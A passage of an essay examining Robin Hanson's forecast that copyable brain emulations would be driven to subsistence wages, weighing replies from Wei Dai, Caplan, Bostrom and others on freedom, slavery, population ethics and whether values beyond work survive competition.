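| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 200,000 | 12.5 | 8% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 | 64% |
| just under 9 | 464,000 | 464,000 | 1 | 100% |

The hundredfold surplus is gone in about nine weeks, even though total income more than quadruples in that time. Starting richer helps little, since a thousandfold surplus would last about thirteen weeks. Slower copying helps much more. If ems doubled every two weeks, the hundredfold surplus would last six months, and if they doubled no faster than the economy, it would last as long as the economy kept growing.

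In practice the fall would take longer than nine weeks. Copies need computers, so in that time the economy would have to go from spending one per cent of its income on running minds to spending all of it. Hanson notes that uploads can multiply only as fast as factories make brains and bodies, and that new workers need time to learn the details of each job, mostly by watching colleagues. Such delays might make the fall take years, but copying would still outpace output. Once the surplus is gone, the number of ems and the size of the economy would grow together. Hanson thinks this also happened among foragers and farmers, whose output rose with their numbers while each person stayed about as poor.

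### Wages, averages and owners

The table combines all income, but wages are only part of it. The rest goes to the owners of computers, buildings, patents and loans. If workers get half of all income, wages fall to running costs after about seven and a half weeks, and nobody can profit from further copies. Average income at that point is still twice the running costs, although the typical em earns only enough to cover its own.

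Hanson's forecast is about the typical mind, as he told Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose LessWrong post *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists possible exceptions to it. Dai asked why median income should matter more than average income, and pointed out that one individual with half the world's income could preserve much of nature even if everyone else lived at subsistence. That is a fair point about nature, but the subsistence objection concerns how free most minds would be, so the median is the right measure for it. The gap between median and average income may also be small, because Hanson expects wages to make up a growing share of world income.

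Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out the difference between wages and wealth with a standard growth model:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is every other kind of capital. A one per cent increase in labour raises output by α per cent, and the other exponents work the same way for their inputs. Hanson's main change is to make labour the sum of humans and machine minds able to do the same work. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine minds, and human wages rise with output per person, as they have historically. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine minds until money spent on one earns the same return as money spent on an ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall as fast as computers get cheaper.

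He chose cautious figures: α of 0.25, β of 0.5 and γ of 0.02, with computer prices halving every two years, the human population growing by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology improving by 1 per cent a year. Output doubles every sixteen years without machine minds and every eighteen months with them. Wages halve every two years once machine minds are in use, so the number of minds must be doubling about every ten and a half months. Income per machine mind therefore falls even though the economy grows ten times as fast.

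Humans can do very well in the same model. If they keep a fixed fraction of all capital, including a claim on what machine minds earn, their incomes rise almost as fast as output. Their wages can rise too if customers insist on being served by real people. If such jobs give human-only labour an exponent of 0.05, human wages grow with the economy, which then doubles every 27 months. For someone who owns nothing and has no such job, wages may fall below what a human body needs. Hanson warned in 1994 that many people would fail to spread their assets in time and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

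The model simplifies by assuming that firms can build any kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out. Hanson also mentioned a projection from past growth rates that put the jump to much faster growth at around 2025, with large uncertainties, but no such jump came that year. The direction of the model's result is more believable than the projected date.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives another reason for wages to fall. Artificial workers could multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital, so each extra worker would have less to work with and add less to output. In Hanson's em economy, wages fall even though factories produce workers and other capital equally fast, because investors keep adding workers until another one would earn only what it costs.

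A falling wage does not necessarily make an em worse off. Her main expense is computing, and in Hanson's model the price of computing falls as fast as her wage, so she can still just afford to run. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, the blogger Bayesian Investor argues that it would be at least as reasonable to call ems rich people with high living expenses. That description is as good as Hanson's, but under either one she has the same amount left to spend on anything besides staying alive.

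### Could space or a guaranteed income help?

Bostrom argues that even expanding into space in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while population can grow exponentially. The reachable territory is a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the expansion time, so doubling the time gives eight times the territory. A population of ems that doubles every week grows eightfold in three weeks. Even ordinary human population growth would eventually outpace expansion. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion, the territory would grow eightfold, while a population growing by one per cent a year would multiply about twenty-thousandfold.

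Bostrom also considers a welfare programme that guarantees every upload a minimum income and lets uploads reproduce without limit. He thinks it would go bankrupt very quickly at any plausible rate of growth. At the growth rates in the table, a programme that began by taking one per cent of all income would need all of it in about nine weeks. It might fail even sooner, because a guarantee removes the market's only limit on copying. Nobody profits from copying a worker who cannot earn her running costs, but a guarantee pays for every copy, including those who never work. To stay solvent, the programme would have to limit copying or refuse to pay for some copies.

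### The dream time

Hanson thinks that poverty would eventually return even if nobody copied a mind. In *This is the Dream Time*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he points out that incomes have risen lately only because output has grown faster than population. If total income doubled just once a century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. After that, any group that keeps having large families will outgrow the economy, and incomes will fall to near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it.

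Hanson calls our era the "dream time" because we are rich enough to hold false beliefs and unadaptive values without suffering much for them. The *Introduction* to The Age of Em describes how unusual this wealth is. Foragers took about a quarter of a million years to double their numbers, and incomes stayed near subsistence through their era and the farming era that followed. Hanson says that a billion people still live at that level. He was still using the phrase "dream time" in an interview, The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025).

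This argument is separate from the one about copying, which is better supported. The dream time ends only when growth does, which could take thousands or millions of years. The argument also assumes a limit on how much value people can get from a given quantity of matter. Dai recalled Hanson once writing that he knew of no such law. Hanson has since argued that the search for better designs has diminishing returns, and that minds like ours can get only limited value from ever finer detail. This is plausible, but nobody can check it. The forecast about ems doesn't depend on such a limit, because copying can outpace growth even while growth is still fast.

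### Six possible exceptions

Two of the six entries on Dai's list would keep incomes up by ending free copying, at least locally. A world government might limit population, or defensive technology might become so good that separate communities could limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out. These are alternatives to an open civilization, so they give no reason to think one would stay rich. Hanson conceded that strong defences could protect incomes in places that used them, but said they would not keep the world's median income high. A later comment in the thread added that they might if something else led most nations to adopt limits.

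Another entry was recurrent disaster, such as plague or war. Disasters sometimes left medieval survivors better paid, but the em population would recover too quickly for the higher pay to last. If a catastrophe destroyed 99 per cent of ems, weekly doubling would replace the losses in under seven weeks.

Dai also suggested that ideas might spread by diverting people's effort from having children to spreading the ideas. Hanson asked why having children couldn't be a good way to spread an idea. His point is stronger for digital minds, because their copies inherit their beliefs intact. A belief system that discouraged copying would therefore spread more slowly than one that encouraged it.

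The fifth possibility was unlimited growth. One participant proposed sending surplus population into newly created universes. Hanson replied that this would help only if each new person could make a universe, because otherwise the migrants would fill the new ones too. Endless growth would keep ems rich only if it were at least as fast as copying.

The remaining scenario starts from the fact that nations need machines as well as people. A nation that spent too much on raising children and too little on machinery would lose wealth and power, so competition might force every nation to control its population. Hanson replied only that Dai should learn more growth theory, but an economist could supply the missing argument. Where machines are plentiful and workers are scarce, one more worker produces a great deal, so anyone free to make a copy will profit by doing so. A nation could keep the ratio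 of machines to minds high only by stopping its citizens from copying. But a modified form of Dai's idea could still work. If armies fight best with a lot of equipment and few soldiers, states that restrict copying might defeat states that don't. Competition between individuals would then push incomes down while competition between states held them up, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

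### Two centuries of failed predictions

One participant in Dai's thread complained that people have predicted Malthusian poverty since Malthus and never seem discouraged when they are wrong. A historian of Rome makes this complaint more carefully in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). The historian accepts that general poverty must follow if population grows exponentially, resources grow linearly and the process has unlimited time. But Malthus was writing just as Britain's population began to grow quickly, because fewer people were dying and families were still large, and he took this growth to be normal. Farming populations had usually grown so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better technique arrived before they reached the limit of their land. The world's population should now peak later this century at about 10.5 billion, and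 farmers can already feed that many.

Another objection in Dai's thread is that there is little evidence that most past societies were close to the limits of their resources. Hanson replied that income per person hardly grew for a million years, as Malthusian theory predicts. A later comment mentions that Tuscany's population did not return to its 1350 level until 1850, which is puzzling if people always multiply until they have used up the available food. Both observations can be true, because incomes may show no long-run trend and still stay well above subsistence for centuries at a time.

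Most of these objections depend on human populations growing slowly. A village with a better plough might eat well for generations before its population caught up. At the rates in the table, if a discovery doubled every em's income, the gain would last about nine days. ACOUP's strongest points about farmers therefore explain why Malthus was wrong about people, but give little reason to think ems would escape subsistence. One of them does apply to ems. Two societies with the same grain per person can still live very differently if one has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct and the other has thatched huts and a well. Ems at subsistence might likewise enjoy anything that costs very little compared with running a mind.

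### Would birth rates recover?

People in rich countries have responded to wealth by having fewer children, the opposite of what Malthus expected. If ems behaved the same way, they might not want many copies of themselves even when they could afford to make them. Hanson replies that low fertility cannot last, because people who want large families will pass that wish on and their descendants will eventually make up most of the population.

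Bostrom cites some evidence that fertility runs in families and communities. Studies from the early 2000s found a genetic influence on how many children people have. Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent more reproductive success than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 per cent less than women with under seven years of schooling. *The Age of Em* adds that the rich had more children than the poor in farming societies but now have fewer, and that people with small families now also have fewer grandchildren.

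Differences of this size would not reverse the fall. If a fifth of a population has 20 per cent more children than the rest, and every child takes after its parents, then after one generation the fertile group has grown from 20 to 23 per cent of the population and the average family is about 0.6 per cent larger. The group becomes a majority after eight generations, or roughly two centuries. If women had 1.5 children on average at the start, the average would still be only about 1.7 when everyone belonged to the fertile group, below the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself. If education spread and cut births by even a fraction of Bostrom's 35 per cent, that would outweigh many generations of selection.

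A reversal would have to come from small groups with much larger families. At the Hutterites' rate of nine children per couple, a community would multiply four and a half times each generation. If half the children left, it would still more than double, and it would stop growing only if seven in nine left. A community of fifty thousand that lost half its children every generation would pass ten billion in about fifteen generations, or four hundred years. But the figure of nine comes from a 1953 study, and no community can be sure of keeping up such a rate. Another of Dai's commenters pointed out that small families are an advantage in the present, and wondered how many children of the strictest groups leave. The evidence suggests that birth rates could recover over several centuries if some fertile groups keep having large families and stay closed to the outside world, but it doesn't show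 whether they will.

Copying would remove most of that uncertainty. A copy doesn't have to grow up, so it can't be raised in the faith and then leave it as an adult. The reluctance of most humans to have many children is therefore only weak evidence that ems would stay few. It suggests that most ems might decline to copy themselves, which Hanson's forecast already allows for.

### When the forecast holds

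The typical em will end up near subsistence if copies can multiply faster than output grows, no authority prevents this, and some capable minds will agree to be copied for low-paid work and compete with one another for it. A shortage of computers would not raise ems' living standards, because they would bid up the rent until the owners of computers collected any income the ems had above subsistence.

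The assumption about competition is the easiest to doubt. Hanson assumes that ems have not organized to keep wages up, and in 1994 he assumed there would be too many willing uploads for them to conspire. But he also expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, and he thinks some of these copy families, or clans, will decide centrally how many copies to make. A million independent lawyers could hardly keep a wage agreement, since each would gain by breaking it, but three clans that supplied all the lawyers might manage it until a fourth clan trained for the job. Such cartels could keep wages above subsistence in some professions for a while. A thousand clans would find it much harder to keep up an agreement across the whole economy.

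Hanson does not expect ems to become as poor as possible either. Minds that copied themselves recklessly would be numerous for a time, then lose out to those that invested well. He defines the lower limit as the point where any further cut in an em's standard of living would reduce her productivity so much that she could not afford even the lower standard. She would keep only the rest and comfort that made her work better.

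### If minds can be edited as well as copied

Hanson's ems are minds that engineers can copy but barely alter, because he thinks brains are too complicated to reorganize usefully. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could modify minds substantially, merge copies or split off parts of them, and that what followed was particularly hard to predict.

The floor under wages would probably drop, because a stripped-down mind that could do only contract law would need less hardware than a lawyer who also remembered her childhood. Bostrom imagines uploads who hire an outside module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one to manage their personal lives. In his scenario, those who insist on doing everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and competition gradually eliminates them. Wages would then fall to the running costs of the cheapest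 system that could do the job. A lawyer with a complete mind could no longer live on what she earned, just as a human could not live on an em's wages.

Editing would also make it easier for investors to find willing workers. Hanson thought someone might change people's values by crude means, such as drugs or even torture, testing them repeatedly on copies of the same mind, but he suspected that human values naturally vary enough to make this unnecessary. With precise editing, an investor could start with the most capable lawyer and remove her objections to the wage.

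It would also become unclear whose income to measure. Participants in Dai's thread discussed a single mind spread over the equivalent of a billion bodies, which could grow without having offspring. A person who acquired a badly fed extra body that caused her no pain would not feel that her average welfare had fallen. Dai asked why competition between such giant minds would not push them down to subsistence too, and someone replied that selection might be weaker between larger units.

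Dai also mentioned a scenario from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which specialized AIs that nobody would consider sentient do most of the work. Free competition would then leave a few rich owners but no poor majority, because the workforce would contain no one who could be poor.

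## How free is a mind that earns only its running costs?

Suppose that copying has pushed down the pay of contract lawyers until one of them earns 100 a month and pays 98 for her hardware, energy and cooling. These figures are invented and lie near the bottom of the range Hanson expects. As in The Age of Em, she works twelve hours a day and runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, so one of her months lasts about 44 minutes in human time.

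### What 2 a month buys

She has 2 left at the end of the month. She must still pay her running costs on a day off, so she has to work 49 days to save for one, and longer breaks take proportionally longer.

| What she wants | What it costs | Time to save for it |
|---|---|---|
| A day off | 3 | 49 days |
| A week between jobs | 23 | 11 months |
| A month's rest | 98 | 4 years |
| Three months without pay to learn another trade | 294 | 12 years |
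| A year off | 1,176 | 49 years |

Interest would shorten the wait for a year off to about 41 years. Or she could save nothing and work 14 minutes less each day.

A small fall in demand would wipe out her surplus. If her wage drops by 5 per cent, she loses 3 a month, and a year's savings last eight months. If it drops by 10 per cent, the savings last three months. But an em can slow down, whereas a farmer whose harvest fell short might starve. At half speed her costs and output both halve, so she still loses money, but only half as much each calendar month, and she can wait for work to pick up. Hanson argues in *The Future of Slavery* that this would keep many poor ems out of slavery, because they "can fall via running slower while remaining free".

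She could do better by pooling her risk. Hanson expects clans to handle finance and labour negotiations for their members, so a million copies of her could each pay their 2 into a common fund. It could support one member in fifty at full speed, so a lawyer who wanted to retrain would not need twelve years of savings first. But the fund would fail when demand for contract law fell, because all the copies would lose income at once. Someone in the clan would also have to decide who had a good enough reason to stop working.

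All of this depends heavily on the wage. At 400 a month, the top of Hanson's range, she could take three months off for every month she worked, so lack of money would not make her unfree. But this would be true only if her clan let her keep what she earned.

### The four freedoms on this budget

No one forbids her anything, so she formally keeps all four freedoms: to copy herself, to change her values, to refuse work or leave, and to live by values that don't pay.

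A digital mind who earns little more than her running costs can still copy herself in practice. A lender will finance a copy who practises contract law, because the copy will earn slightly more than she costs, but not one who wants to paint. She can also edit her own values as long as the change doesn't cut her output by more than 2 per cent. This means she can easily make herself more diligent, but making herself care more about her friends could bankrupt her.

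She can turn down a client only if another will hire her within days. She may also lose the people she knows if she leaves the firm, since Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together and thinks team members will mostly socialize with one another. For values that earn her no money, she has her 14 minutes and whatever remains of the other twelve hours after sleep.

Hanson's account of slavery gives a way to judge her freedom to leave. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and notes that free employees often sell some of them for short periods. He says these employees differ from slaves who manage their own work mainly in how easily they can change jobs. By that measure, a lawyer who needs twelve years of savings to change trades is partway to slavery, although no one owns her, while one who can draw on a clan's fund is much further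 from it.

### Retiring in slow motion

Hanson describes another way out. An em can retire by running very slowly, which he calls very cheap. Running costs are proportional to speed, so each month she experiences costs 98 at any speed. Slowing down helps because her savings have more time to grow between one experienced month and the next.

Hanson's working estimate is that the em economy doubles every calendar month. If her savings grow as fast, she can continuously spend about 69 per cent of them each calendar month without reducing them. She can then live on the proceeds for as long as growth lasts once she has

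savings = 98 × speed ÷ 0.69

where speed is a multiple of human speed. To retire at human speed she needs about 141, which takes her six years to save. At a thousandth of human speed she needs 0.14, or two days' saving. To stop work and keep running at her present speed she needs about 141,000, which would take about 470 years even with interest, and Hanson expects ems to stop being competitive after a few centuries.

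She can therefore leave, and this strengthens her position at work, because an employer can't frighten her with eviction once she can afford to go. But after one calendar month of retirement at human speed, her former colleagues will have lived through 83 years, so she could hardly return to her job or her friends. She could still play music with other retirees who ran at her speed.

Slow retirees also depend on institutions that change quickly relative to them. Hanson says the instability of em civilization limits how long they can expect to live, and he guesses that the whole em era will last only a year or two. A retiree at human speed would experience that full year or two, while one who chose a cheaper retirement at a thousandth of human speed would experience only nine to eighteen hours.

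They also depend on fast growth. Caplan would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the present growth rate. If the economy doubled only every ten years, the lawyer would have to save for about 700 years to retire at human speed, but less than nine months to retire at a thousandth of that speed. A new copy who starts in debt cannot begin saving until she has paid it off. Slow retirement preserves the freedom to refuse work, at least for ems with some savings, but it does much less for anyone who wants to take part in her own society without working in its market.

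### Hanson's case for the subsistence life

Hanson doesn't think the lawyer has a bad life. Caplan objected that no parent would be comforted to hear that most humans and animals have lived as poorly as their child will. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had called this fact "worth remembering" and had not told anyone not to worry. Caplan replied that Hanson keeps presenting the em world favourably and then, when criticised, claims only to be describing it.

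The historical comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks poor lives are worthless, but it is little evidence of freedom, since a common condition can still be an unfree one. Hanson's better argument is that em poverty would lack most of what makes human poverty hard. Ems need not be hungry, exhausted, sick or dirty. They could have excellent entertainment, and poverty would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor. Long working hours have precedents too. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, compared with 84 for the lawyer if she never takes a day off.

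The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander feared that competition would remove even an em's rest, leaving ems who never want to think about anything except their current task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make workers more productive and that wandering minds notice hidden problems. He added that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person an em economy would copy with little change.

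This is a good reason to expect that ems will rest. But one of Hanson's readers asked why they would have leisure, meaning time to work on whatever they choose, even if no one would buy the result. Hanson's argument applies only to breaks that raise output enough to cover their cost.

Hanson's remaining defence is that ems would come from people who want the life. In *The Future of Slavery* he expects the first ems to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, because early scanning would destroy the brain. *Caplan Debate Status* concludes that either these people expect decent treatment or someone has killed them against their will. This makes it likely that the first ems will start out with decent prospects, but it is much weaker evidence about later ones, because Hanson expects the next scans to be of the most promising young children, who can't volunteer in any serious sense.

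Later copies raise another difficulty, because they too have to live with the original's decision to be copied. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that some people would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies. The copy of an egoist would be an egoist too, so it would have strong reasons to object.

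Hanson accepts that readers may disagree with his view of these lives. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him telling those who would still disown such descendants after studying them in detail, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

### Would employers copy the docile?

Caplan (2016) doubts that the lawyer would have even formal freedom. He expects most ems to be, in effect, slaves with little human personality. He argues that neither most people nor the law would treat ems as human. The humans who made the first ems would decide which brains to copy and how the copies lived, and self-interest would lead them to enslave the copies.

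Caplan's most original argument is about information. Slave owners who can't tell what each slave is capable of have reason to moderate their threats, because an owner who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine in ten. Copying would let an owner find out what a mind can do by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and seeing what they achieve. The owner could then threaten to torture any later copy that fell short. Owners would also choose docile minds, which Caplan says in *Robin's Turing Test* are more profitable because nobody has to spend resources frightening them into compliance. This doesn't trouble Caplan, who thinks ems wouldn't be conscious, but anyone who thinks they would be has to read it as a warning.

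Hanson first answered that, historically, slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called some statements in this review of the literature simply wrong and others contestable. The figure for the South is certainly too low, because the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states.

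Hanson's argument from the nature of the work is stronger. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, he notes that owners beat slaves in artisan jobs, cities and households less than field slaves and paid them more, arguably because their work was more complex. He expects most em jobs to be complex, and thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with pain. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he challenges Caplan to name any highly productive worker as robot-like as the ems Caplan described.

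Caplan replied that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that terror works on those who aren't, even in complex jobs. His example is the Soviet nuclear scientists, who feared execution and quickly built Stalin a bomb. This is only one case, and a poor test of what fear can do, because Soviet spies had also supplied American designs.

An owner who seized everything the lawyer earned would gain only 2 a month after paying her running costs. A supervisor who also costs 98 to run would have to oversee 49 slaves just to cover her own costs. Hanson therefore says that low wages remove most of the profit from owning ems. Slavery would be profitable only if coercion raised output by more than it cost, so Caplan's argument works only if fear makes a good lawyer noticeably better. The evidence from human workers is against him, though none of it comes from workers whose limits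 an owner could measure by testing copies of them.

A reader of Caplan's post added that if a human owner checked on his ems once a day, they would go about three of their own years between checks. Caplan could answer that loyal ems would supervise the others. The reader expected em managers to sympathize with em workers, as human managers do with human workers, but an owner who selects workers for docility can also select managers for harshness.

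Hanson concedes that slavery with full control would probably be efficient in some parts of the em economy, and that if the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of those jobs. So the lawyer's formal freedom depends on a law against owning her, and on someone able to enforce it. Competition won't produce such a law, though an open society can adopt one.

### Minds that cling to life

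In 1994 Hanson predicted that selection would favour people "who value life even when life is hard". This is reassuring only if valuing life means finding it good, and a mind may want to stay alive without enjoying anything. Two lawyers might both find life on 100 a month miserable. One ends it, as Hanson expects ems will usually have the right to do. The other can't bear to die, and agrees to be copied for the same reason. Soon all the lawyers are copies of her, and an observer who saw that none of them chose to die would conclude that they found life worth living.

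Hanson replies that productive people tend to be happier, so an economy that selects for productivity should also select for contentment. This reply has some force at subsistence, because if misery cut the lawyer's output by more than 2 per cent, she could not cover her costs and happier lawyers would replace her. But Hanson also grants that people can feel pain they strongly dislike throughout long, productive lives, and that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain although they were worse off. He thinks such threats raised output in simple physical work but would rarely do so in complex work. The happiness of ems therefore depends on the kind of work they do, and their willingness to go on living is very weak evidence of it.

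Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most em work. Each would end or retire by the close of the working day, often after a single hour. In 1994 he compared such an ending to forgetting what happened at a party because you were too drunk, and predicted that evolution would favour people who saw it that way.

The comparison works well for very short-lived copies. When a spur ends after an hour, another copy survives with all its memories except that hour's, much as a patient survives an operation she can't recall. A copy who has worked for a year has friendships and plans that no one else has, and deleting her ends them. Hanson says it isn't clear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies diverge, but either way a longer-lived copy has more to lose.

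Consent is also an unusual problem for spurs, because a spur remembers agreeing to the arrangement but may see it differently once she is the one about to end. If she changes her mind halfway through the hour, she has no savings and no job to go to. The law could give every spur the right to retire slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, this would take the 0.14 calculated above, slightly more than running her for the hour costs, so it would roughly double the cost of hour-long work. Firms that could find spurs willing to accept deletion would lobby against such a law or evade it. Retirement at a millionth of human speed would cost almost nothing, but a calendar year would feel to her like about half a minute.

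### Can selection make a choice unfree?

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in Sour Grapes (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have shaped, usually without noticing, to fit what they can get. Someone who stops wanting an education because she can't have one does not become free by being content. The economist Amartya Sen similarly warned that very deprived people may appear to be doing well because they have learned to take pleasure in small mercies.

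Among ems at subsistence, selection makes the desire for free time less common without any em having to talk herself out of it. Ems who badly want a free afternoon earn slightly less and leave fewer copies, so those who never cared about free afternoons become the majority. They might look like Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, but the fox changes his own preferences.

One natural test for an adaptive preference is whether the person would choose differently if the obstacle disappeared. The fox who calls the grapes sour would eat them if someone lowered the branch. A lawyer whose ancestors survived because they loved work would turn down a year's paid holiday, so by this test her preference is not adaptive. It is hers in the same sense as a taste anyone is born with. An employer who had edited her mind to remove the wish for a holiday could be accused of manipulating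 her. Investors who search for what Hanson calls the most "extreme and pliable" values fall between these two cases, because they choose which minds will be numerous without altering any of them.

Such a lawyer really does want her life, but her satisfaction doesn't make her free. Berlin saw that if freedom meant being able to do whatever one wants, people could become free by giving up their wants, and a contented slave would count as a free man. He concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open to someone, whether or not they wish to go through them. By that standard, the lawyer who loves her work is no freer than a colleague on the same 2 a month who longs for a holiday, though she minds less.

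Selection can also remove the minds who would use their freedom to change the rules. The survivors would still have the right to organize, but few would want to. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hughes complains that Hanson's world would eliminate the uploads who might want unions or minimum wage laws and keep those willing to work for subsistence.

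### Is permission enough?

Some philosophers would still call the lawyer entirely free. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that a worker who must take a badly paid job or starve, because other people's choices have left him no better option, still chooses voluntarily as long as those people acted within their rights. The lawyer's case is very similar, since her rivals were entitled to copy themselves and charge less, and no one forced her to do anything. On this view, an open civilization stays free however poor its members become, so the subsistence objection fails.

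Nozick's view usefully separates wrongs from misfortunes. A slave and a poor lawyer may have equally little spare time, but someone has wronged the slave. But the view also makes freedom a much weaker reason for openness. If the lawyer is fully free with 14 minutes a day to spend as she likes, a civilization could be fully free even if almost everyone in it did nothing but work. Defenders of openness usually want more than that, such as a variety of lives and room to experiment, which take time and money.

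*Poverty* (Schmidtz 2024) introduces a collection of essays whose shared theme is that understanding poverty requires treating poor people as agents, not as mouths to feed. For ems, this means cheap comfort and good entertainment don't settle whether an em is free, because they only provide for its needs and wants. Poor ems can still have agency, because they can save, insure one another, move and retire.

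The subsistence objection is therefore right about a lawyer who must live alone on 2 a month. She keeps her formal freedom but loses most of her power to refuse work or to live by values that don't pay. A clan that insures its members, a wage of even twice her running costs, or a secure slow retirement would restore much of that power. The objection depends on competition eliminating all three, and it is more convincing about the wage than about the others.

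### Many poor lives against fewer free ones

A defender of openness can accept all of this and still argue that openness lets far more ems exist. Hanson told Hughes that the only way to keep uploads' wages far above the cost of creating them would be to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. The poorest uploads in money terms, he said, would be the ones that such a policy prevented. In The Age of Em, he judges that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, which count how many creatures find their lives worth living.

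This is an argument from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different people in them. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Derek Parfit showed in Reasons and Persons (1984) that, on this view, however good the lives of ten billion people may be, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and could not accept it, though some philosophers do.

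Suppose contract lawyers earn 100 million a month in total. An open market might divide this among a million lawyers earning 100 each, while a limit on copying might divide it among half a million earning 200 each. (The wage might not quite double, because fewer lawyers do less work.) On the total view, the larger population is better unless the richer lives are more than twice as good. The larger population is probably better if most of what makes an em's life good costs little, such as friendship and beautiful virtual surroundings, and the smaller one is probably better if what matters most is free time.

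The answer changes if the goal is to maximize freedom. The million lawyers can each take off 14 minutes a day, for a total of 240,000 hours. The half million can each take off about six hours, for a total of roughly three million. Half as many lawyers have nearly thirteen times as much free time between them, so even someone who only adds up everyone's freedom would prefer the limit, before subtracting any freedom lost by enforcing it.

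Hanson's remark about uploads who never exist can also be challenged. When a limit on copying prevents a copy from being made, there is no poor person who lacks what others have. Many philosophers think we have reason to improve people's lives but no comparable reason to create more people who would have good lives. On their view, the richer half million have gained and nobody has lost, except any would-be parents and lenders whom the limit stopped. The question remains open, and anyone who thinks it good that humanity continues has some sympathy with Hanson's side.

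But a defender who relies on numbers now supports openness for the sake of welfare, and values freedom only as far as it produces welfare. The same reasoning would justify Caplan's docile slaves if they were conscious, content and numerous enough, and an authority that made reluctant lawyers copy themselves. It doesn't particularly favour competition, either. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could collectively gain so much from resources that they would have superhumanly strong claims on them. If the aim is total welfare, the best use of a computer may be to run a mind designed to enjoy itself, but an open market would give that computer to the lawyer who earns 100.

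## Can values other than growth survive open competition?

The lawyer who earns 100 a month still has 14 minutes a day for music or friends, and she still wants them. Selection could eliminate both that free time and the desire for music or friends, and it may eventually leave a population in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom described the loss of such desires and the loss of consciousness in 2004. He wasn't predicting either, but wanted to make people less confident that evolution leads somewhere good.

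### The mindless outsourcers

In one scenario, uploads keep outsourcing their thinking to hired modules until competition eliminates every whole mind. A module that fits only one mind has few customers, so competition would favour modules that follow a common standard. Some modules might only translate between standards. The economy would then consist of modules and assemblies of modules, none of which need resemble a person.

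Bostrom asks how much anyone should care about these assemblies and their modules, and compares the assemblies to companies and the modules to brain tissue. People close a multinational company without remorse when it stops serving anyone, however complex it is, because they assume it feels nothing beyond what its members feel. A surgeon does no wrong to a piece of brain tissue by removing it to help the rest of the brain. If these comparisons hold, a rich and technologically advanced civilization could contain no one whose welfare matters, which Bostrom says would make it, in a sense, an uninhabited society. He doesn't object to the switch from neurons to computers, since he thinks a conscious machine matters as much as a conscious human.

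The scenario assumes that minds can be split into modules that work well with modules from other minds. Perhaps an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed with, and both need an executive module adapted to them. The cheapest worker would then be about the size of a whole mind, much as companies keep some jobs in-house because contracting them out costs too much. Bostrom allows for this but sees no strong reason to expect it. The design of human minds may be best only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another. Nor does anyone know whether an assembly of hired modules would be conscious. If it were, the society would be strange but would still contain conscious beings.

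### All work and no fun

In the other scenario, workers remain whole, conscious minds, but joking, dancing, sport, philosophy and friendship become rare or vanish. People enjoy these things because the enjoyment helped their ancestors leave descendants, and it may not keep doing so. Bostrom imagines that the fittest life might be non-stop repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

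Breaks that make workers more productive would survive. A more ambitious hope is that art and play would survive too, as ways to advertise ability. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so peahens can judge his health by it. Similarly, an em who writes good poetry after a full day of contract law shows that she has ability to spare.

Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays would preserve much of value. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. Employers and allies could also check a mind's abilities directly. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind might certify its talents using fewer resources than the mind would need to write a poem. Even if extravagant displays survived, they might be worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest, for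 example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

The point about auditors is the most damaging because it applies to jobs and alliances as well as courtship. But an auditor can certify only what someone knows how to measure. A firm that wanted originality might still learn more from the poem than from an audit, so some art could survive in trades where talent is hard to test.

### How fast a small advantage wins

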